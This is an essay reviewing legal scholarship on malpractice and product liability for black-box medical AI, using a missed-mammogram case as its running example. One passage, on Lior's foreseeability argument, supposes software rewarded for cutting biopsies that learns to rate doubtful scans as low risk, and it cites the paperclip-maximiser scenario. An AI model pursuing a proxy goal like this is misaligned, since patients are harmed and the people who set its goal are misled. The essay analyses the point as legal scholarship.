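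Sundholm would hold the enterprise liable only if it fails, as a whole, to meet a standard of care based on the tool's usual performance. In his example, the fifth update to DLeye misses disease in an image that all four earlier versions would have caught. A competent clinician would have missed it too, so the patient would probably lose an ordinary malpractice case, but under Sundholm's rule the enterprise would pay. The patient's lawyers could prove the failure by running an earlier version on the same image, without having to explain how the software works internally.

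Average performance cannot show whether a single miss breached the standard, because the fifth version might miss this image and still be better overall. Sundholm leans toward liability even then, which is hard to reconcile with a standard based on averages. In the same footnote, he says he would ideally prefer Vladeck's stricter rule, and he hopes the fault condition will make some version of shared liability easier to adopt. His standard is also lower for a mediocre tool than for an excellent one, though he expects competition to keep developers improving.

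Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, a paper from March 2026, would drop fault entirely for physical injuries, including those from medical AI. Manufacturers and the organizations that deploy AI would pay for all physical injuries arising from its use, under a federal scheme modeled on workers' compensation. Logue sets three conditions:

- The AI enterprise can prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else who would respond to liability.
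- Consumers have little incentive to avoid risky products, partly because their health insurers don't charge more for using them.
- The remaining risk is insurable because injuries are largely independent of one another.

Logue rejects such a scheme for financial AI because a market crash hits every investor at once. The same problem could arise in medicine, since one faulty update can repeat an error in every hospital that installs it. A no-fault scheme for diagnosis would also have to decide which injuries count. An injury in a car crash plainly arises from the car, but a patient with a missed tumor was already ill, and someone must still determine how much of the harm came from the delay.

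Geistfeld draws the opposite conclusion from the fact that patients already have insurance. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), he argues that strict enterprise liability would duplicate existing coverage and raise the total cost of insurance. Patients would be worse off if the gain in safety was worth less to them than the extra cost. The size of each amount for medical AI is an empirical question and could differ between a mammogram reader and a surgical robot.

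In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, Sie objects on principle. He argues that tort law exists to let people hold those who wronged them to account, so if no one breached a duty to the patient, there is no tort, however badly she was hurt. This is a strong objection to Chan's proposal and a weaker one to Sundholm's, which requires a failure by the enterprise but can still make a blameless physician pay. Sie would compensate patients outside tort law, through a no-fault program like the one the United States has for vaccine injuries. He therefore disagrees with Logue mainly about whether tort law should expand to compensate injured patients, rather than about whether they should receive money.

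### A modified standard of care

The third remedy, which Sullivan and Schweikart take from Nicholson Price, keeps the existing defendants and the need to prove negligence. Hospitals and clinicians would be liable for harm if they had not adequately evaluated and validated the software.

Price scaled this duty to risk, a feature that Sullivan and Schweikart leave out but Benny Chan describes. A hospital might need little validation before following a suggestion to repeat a harmless scan. It would need more before relying on software to tell a patient with a suspicious lump that she needs no further tests. Validation would probably mean procedural checks or independent computations by a third party, rather than a clinical trial. For the riskiest and most counterintuitive interventions, such as removing an organ that looks healthy, no check on a black box would be enough.

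This approach gives the patient a claim she can prove. Suppose her hospital never tested the mammogram software on its own past cases, and a test would have shown that it missed many cancers in women with dense breasts. She would have to show that a careful hospital would have run the test and then given women like her an ultrasound, and that the ultrasound would probably have found her tumor, but she would not have to explain why the software missed those cancers. Local testing matters because a system that is safe in one hospital can be considerably less safe in another with different staff and procedures.

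A court could impose such a duty under existing negligence law. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that hospitals must take reasonable care to maintain safe equipment and must adopt adequate rules to ensure good care. Validating software fits easily under both duties, although other courts may hesitate, as the New Mexico court did in *Parker*.

The law's move away from custom also helps. If negligence is judged by custom, a physician who relies on untested software isn't negligent as long as most colleagues do the same. By 2009, half the states had adopted a reasonable-physician standard instead, according to an article by Michael Greenberg. In states that follow the American Law Institute's 2024 restatement, a jury could find that the whole profession had trusted the software too much.

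Despite these advantages, Sullivan and Schweikart leave the third remedy out of their closing paragraph, where they call for "novel legal standards and models" and name only AI personhood and common enterprise liability. The omission makes existing law look less adaptable than the third remedy suggests.

The remedy has limits, some of which Price acknowledged. A hospital that tested its software properly would not be liable if the software later missed a tumor, so some injured patients would go uncompensated. Fear of liability could also make hospitals too cautious about useful tools. Small hospitals may lack the data and expertise for a meaningful test. Software that changes also has to be tested again, so a hospital that had validated the fourth version of DLeye would still need to test the fifth.

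The duty also depends on records. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Alex Chan (2026) models how the best liability rule may be negligence, strict liability or even no liability, depending on what the record of a case can show. But developers help to design that record. A company worried about lawsuits could attach a warning to every low-risk rating, so that every file makes it seem the radiologist should have looked again.

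## Later use of the article and the case against its conclusion

Schweikart wrote about the subject again in 2021, this time alone, in an article for a symposium at the University of Minnesota Law School. Schweikart kept the same three remedies and still concluded that traditional tort law fits black-box AI badly, but revised several of the claims behind that conclusion. Some of the revisions make existing law look more useful than it did in 2019.

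### What Schweikart changed in 2021

Schweikart adds a discussion of bad data, which he separates from opacity. Opacity is inherent in this kind of machine learning, while bad data is the fault of developers who train a system on it, or of hospitals and physicians who use the system on patients unlike those in its training data. He cites an estimate that at most medical centers, more than 30 to 40 percent of records have missing or wrong information on race and ethnicity.

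The distinction helps the woman whose mammogram the software misread, because a jury can find fault with a company's choice of training data without knowing how the software reached her rating. Schweikart does not draw this conclusion. He asks how a patient could establish a breach of duty when nobody knows the AI's reasoning, as if the breach had to be the AI's own.

He also considers *res ipsa loquitur*, the rule that lets a jury infer negligence from the accident itself, and expects it to help only sometimes. Harm from AI may be too rare and too hard to trace, and with many developers involved, it may be that no single party had exclusive control.

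Informed consent is another new topic. Physicians must tell patients about the risks, benefits and alternatives of a proposed treatment, and Schweikart takes from Glenn Cohen three situations in which AI could lead to a claim:

- A physician relies on AI to make up for inexperience and does not tell the patient.
- The patient does not know that AI influenced part of the treatment, such as the choice of surgical technique.
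- The physician has an undisclosed financial interest in the system.

In all three, the patient complains that the physician failed to tell her something, which she can prove without understanding the software. She would usually also have to show that disclosure would have changed the decision. The woman with the missed tumor might say she would have asked for a second reading, but she would need evidence that a second reader would have found the tumor.

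Schweikart only partly corrects the 2019 article's account of the learned intermediary doctrine. He correctly explains that the doctrine may protect a manufacturer from failure-to-warn claims over risks it disclosed to physicians, but then quotes Allain's overstatement that the doctrine prevents patients from suing device makers directly. He also drops the article's claim that only the hardware of an AI system would count as a device, and reports that there are arguments on both sides.

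The remedies also change. The 2019 article does not specify the standard of care that an AI with legal personhood would have to meet. In 2021 Schweikart follows Vladeck, who expected courts to compare a driverless car with other driverless cars. Under that standard, a court would compare the mammogram system with rival systems instead of with a radiologist. The patient could run her scan through those systems, but if most of them also missed the tumor, she would probably lose, even if any competent radiologist would have seen it.

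Schweikart now describes common enterprise liability more narrowly, as Vladeck did, as liability shared among the companies that design, program and manufacture the product. In the 2019 article, those who use the product shared liability too.

The 2019 article left the modified standard of care out of its closing paragraph, but Schweikart now calls it "possibly the most natural solution" and expects it to develop through ordinary malpractice cases or a professional guideline. Under this standard, physicians would have to learn how a system was developed, what its risks are and whether it suits their own patients. As AI improves, a physician who ignores its advice could also be negligent.

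He predicts that the law will adopt some mix of the three remedies, and that developers and physicians will fight over who bears more of the liability. He says personhood and common enterprise liability put most of it on developers, while a new standard of care can put it on physicians. Common enterprise liability does put most of it on developers in the 2021 version, but not in the 2019 version.

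Schweikart also quotes Sara Gerke and colleagues, who argue that the best rule depends on which problem worries people most. If the main worry is that AI will injure many patients, lawmakers might keep the current malpractice system, because it deters carelessness and compensates victims. They might prefer a different system if people worry more that physicians will ignore useful AI for fear of lawsuits. On this view, current law could be a reasonable choice, a possibility the 2019 article did not consider.

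### Who has used the article

According to the tracking service Altmetric, 19 users have shared Sullivan and Schweikart's article on X, and 172 have saved it in the reference manager Mendeley. Among the Mendeley users whose field is known, the largest groups were in medicine and dentistry (24) and the social sciences (22). People save many articles that they never cite, so these figures are better evidence of interest than of influence.

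The most extensive reuse is in Japan, where Akiko Funabashi translated the whole article for a health ministry research report, under the title *ＡＩにより生じた損害と現行の不法行為責任の考え方* ("Injury caused by AI and current thinking on tort liability"). The provisional translation contains some significant errors. Its heading for common enterprise liability means "liability of ordinary companies", although the paragraph below correctly explains that the parties share the burden. It also renders Chinen's remark that attributing machines' behavior to people becomes "more tenuous" as "more cautious". The translation repeats the article's mistaken statement that patients cannot sue device makers directly.

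That statement also appears in later medical literature. Nitiéma (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, analyzed comments that health care workers had posted on an online forum. In discussing liability, Nitiéma writes, without citing a source, that the learned intermediary doctrine "prevents patients from suing medical device manufacturers directly". Later in the same paragraph, Nitiéma cites Sullivan and Schweikart, along with two other works, for the idea of giving AI personhood and insurance. The wording about the doctrine is nearly identical to Sullivan and Schweikart's, though Nitiéma could have found it elsewhere.

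Cestonaro, Delicati and colleagues (2023) then repeated the statement in *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, citing Nitiéma. Readers may reasonably treat a systematic review as more reliable than a single article, but this one summarized what others had written about liability, and most of the 23 articles it included were perspectives or nonsystematic reviews. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* gives the correct, narrower version, which covers only failure-to-warn claims.

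The same review gives a rough idea of how often medical writers have taken up the remedies. By its summary, three of the 23 articles raise AI personhood as a solution, and only Benny Chan's proposes common enterprise liability. Several others would base liability on how much the software does on its own. Abràmoff and colleagues, for example, would make the developer liable for harm from autonomous AI that a clinic used properly, but leave the physician liable when AI merely assists. Cestonaro and colleagues themselves suggest treating the hospital as the custodian of a "diagnostic assistant" and requiring it to buy insurance for that risk. This would provide much of what the insurance part of the personhood proposal offers, without making the software a legal person.

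Two works from outside the medical journals also list Sullivan and Schweikart in their references. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) deals with the burden of proof, and *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026) covers working with lawyers to anticipate the legal risks of medical AI.

Sundholm cites the 2021 article, as does Drabiak (2022) in *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*. Drabiak uses it to explain how developers in different places build separate parts of one system, and to support the claim that AI tools differ from older decision aids because their makers intend them to drive or even replace physicians' judgment. But Schweikart wrote that medical AI is typically the kind that assists physicians.

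Drabiak views tort law more favorably than Schweikart does. Drabiak describes malpractice, informed consent, hospital liability and product liability as ways to make AI safer, since each gives someone a reason to test it.

A statistic from the 2019 article also appears in later work, though the article may not be its source. In 2023 Hodge wrote that about 86 percent of medical providers use some form of AI. The figure matches the Tata survey's, which the trade press had reported in 2017. But that survey was not limited to providers, so it did not show that 86 percent of them used AI.

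Nitiéma and Drabiak cite the two articles only as background and do not examine whether current doctrine is insufficient. Specialists in tort law have examined that question most closely, and several of them disagree with Sullivan and Schweikart.

### The case for existing doctrine

Abraham and Sharkey think opacity is less of an obstacle than scholars have assumed. In an article due to appear in the *California Law Review* in 2027, they argue that it is a problem only when liability depends on somebody's state of mind or on how the AI reached its decision. Negligence depends on neither, because it compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done. Courts have always judged people this way, including radiologists, since nobody can inspect their thoughts. The test for a defective design likewise concerns the product and the harm it can cause.

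This directly answers Schweikart's question about breach. The woman with the missed tumor can show that the company tested the software on too few women with dense breasts, or that it learned of the misses and did nothing, without having to show that the software's reasoning was flawed. Her evidence would be test records, complaints and emails, as in a case about any other product.

An objective test can still be hard for a patient to meet. Suppose the software works well for most women and badly for those with dense breasts. Under the rule for prescription devices that Sullivan and Schweikart quote, a design is defective only if reasonable providers would not prescribe the device to any class of patients. They would still use this software for the first group, so a woman with dense breasts would lose her design claim without anyone looking inside the black box. The rule itself would defeat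 her claim, as it would for a patient with a badly designed implant. She would also have to prove causation, and Abraham and Sharkey's point about breach and defect does not make that easier.

Lior challenges two other arguments in the 2019 article, about foreseeability and control. On foreseeability, she divides AI failures into three kinds. Existing rules on negligence and intentional wrongs cover misuse by people. A malfunction usually causes the sort of damage anyone would expect. The difficult kind is an alignment failure, in which the AI pursues a goal other than the one people gave it. If a developer rewarded its mammogram software for reducing unnecessary biopsies, for instance, the software might rate doubtful scans as low risk.

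Whether such a failure is foreseeable depends on how broadly a court describes it. Few people could predict exactly which scans the software would misrate, but developers know that AI systems can learn the wrong goal. Lior wants courts to use the broader description because companies sell these systems knowing about the problem. Under the narrower description, companies could escape liability by citing unpredictability they had accepted.

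Lior's argument is persuasive for the biopsy example, where the harm is a missed cancer, but less so as a general rule. She even cites a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips destroys the world as evidence that catastrophic harm from AI is foreseeable. If a description that broad is enough, almost any injury would qualify, and foreseeability would no longer limit liability. Judges and juries decide how broadly to describe the harm using their "judgment and common sense", so similar cases could be decided differently.

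On control, Sullivan and Schweikart argued that vicarious liability breaks down as machines become autonomous. Lior thinks the doctrine suits AI especially well. An employer can escape liability if an employee was pursuing personal business, but that defense wouldn't apply to an AI system, which has none. The court would only have to identify the system's principal, the person or company best able to monitor and guide it. At first this will often be the developer, and later the hospital that operates the system. If several parties share control, each would be liable for the whole award.

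For the patient, Lior's version of vicarious liability comes close to common enterprise liability without requiring a new doctrine. But it stretches the existing one, because an employer is ordinarily liable for an employee's *negligence*, and software cannot be negligent until a court decides what standard it must meet. Vicarious liability therefore lacks a standard for software, the same gap that Schweikart tried to fill for personhood.

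Lior rejects the idea that AI is an independent agent with no principal. She cites a case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. Although the case involved a small sum and no injury, it illustrates how a company could use AI personhood to avoid paying.

Lior's remaining suggestion is market share liability, which California's Supreme Court created in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* for women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug given during pregnancy. The daughters' injuries appeared years later, when they could no longer tell which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. Lior thinks this could work for AI injuries that take years to appear, although she acknowledges that courts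 have been reluctant to use it beyond DES. It would do little for the mammogram patient, because a hospital normally knows whose software it bought and competing mammogram systems are not interchangeable in the way the pills were.

Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, defends existing doctrine against proposals to make all harm from AI subject to strict liability. An AI-enabled treadmill and an AI demolition robot pose very different risks, so he sees no reason to put them under one strict rule. He also argues that no current theory of tort law can justify treating AI injuries differently from all others. This argument applies to the broadest version of common enterprise liability, which would need to explain why the mammogram patient can recover without proof of fault when a woman whose radiologist missed the same tumor without software must prove negligence.

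Abraham and Sharkey also oppose a single rule for AI, but they are open to changing the law. They would use negligence for some applications, product liability for others, and strict liability or new legislation where those fit better. They consider choosing among these rules a bigger challenge than the black box problem. Their position is therefore compatible with a special rule for some medical AI, if someone can explain what makes that AI different.

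Part of the disagreement is about what tort law is for. Schweikart says that all three remedies aim to give injured patients some form of redress, so leaving a patient uncompensated counts as a failure of the law. Henderson accepts that AI will cause some harms that are not torts, and expects insurance to cover most of them. Under his approach, a patient whose tumor was too faint for anyone to see would lose in court if the software was as good as any available, and Henderson would not regard that as a defect in tort law. Lior also gives insurance a large role, because insurers can reward careful customers and will set premiums more accurately as they collect data on AI injuries.

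### Evidence from courts and mock jurors

Court decisions offer only limited evidence on who is right. Few had involved AI, so Michelle Mello and Neel Guha included conventional software in their analysis of more than 800 tort cases from health care and other fields, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in January 2024. Mello describes the signals about AI itself as "pretty faint" in Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*, but she thinks there are enough cases on conventional software to suggest how courts will approach AI.

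These cases show that courts have long dealt with injuries from software. They are weaker evidence about black boxes, because an engineer can often trace an error in a conventional program. They also leave out patients who settled early or could not find a lawyer willing to take an expensive case. Two years later, a law firm's survey still found little case law on patients injured through AI. That would support Sullivan and Schweikart's conclusion only if the reason is that injured patients cannot get into court. It could also mean that few patients have been injured or that courts have not yet decided their cases.

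Mello and Guha also found presentation materials in which lawyers strongly warned clients about the liability risks of AI. Mello worries that such advice could stop clinicians from using tools that would help patients. If so, legal uncertainty is already doing some harm, even if courts eventually handle the cases well.

Because there are few court cases to study, researchers have run experiments with mock jurors. In a 2021 study, Kevin Tobia and colleagues described a physician whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. They varied whether an AI system had recommended standard or nonstandard care and whether the physician had followed its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, jurors judged physicians who accepted the advice more favorably than those who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice gave physicians no similar protection.

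In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested a situation closer to the mammogram case. They asked 1,334 adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. When the AI had found the abnormality, 73% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 79% in the cancer case. When the AI had missed it too, the figures were 50% and 64%, not significantly different from those for a radiologist who had used no AI. The mammogram example resembles the cases in which the AI also missed the abnormality, because the software rated the woman's scan as low risk.

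Participants in both experiments could assign blame without knowing how the AI worked, which fits the view that opacity matters little in a claim against a physician. But they read short summaries alone, while real jurors hear competing experts, receive instructions from a judge and have to agree with one another.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) extends this kind of research to generative AI. It examines how mock jurors reassign fault from the AI and how they respond to "liability cliffs", where a small change in someone's share of the fault greatly changes the damages. In many states, for example, a plaintiff who is more than half to blame recovers nothing. Since the law does not let jurors make the AI itself pay, where they reassign its share can greatly affect how much the injured person recovers.

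The experiments by Tobia and Bernstein are about physicians, but opacity causes the most trouble in a claim against the company that made the software. A mock trial of that company would test Sullivan and Schweikart's argument better. Some jurors would hear an engineer explain the error, and others would see only the system's error rates. The mock trial still wouldn't cover patients like Roland Mracek, who sued over the surgical robot and whose case ended before a jury could hear it.
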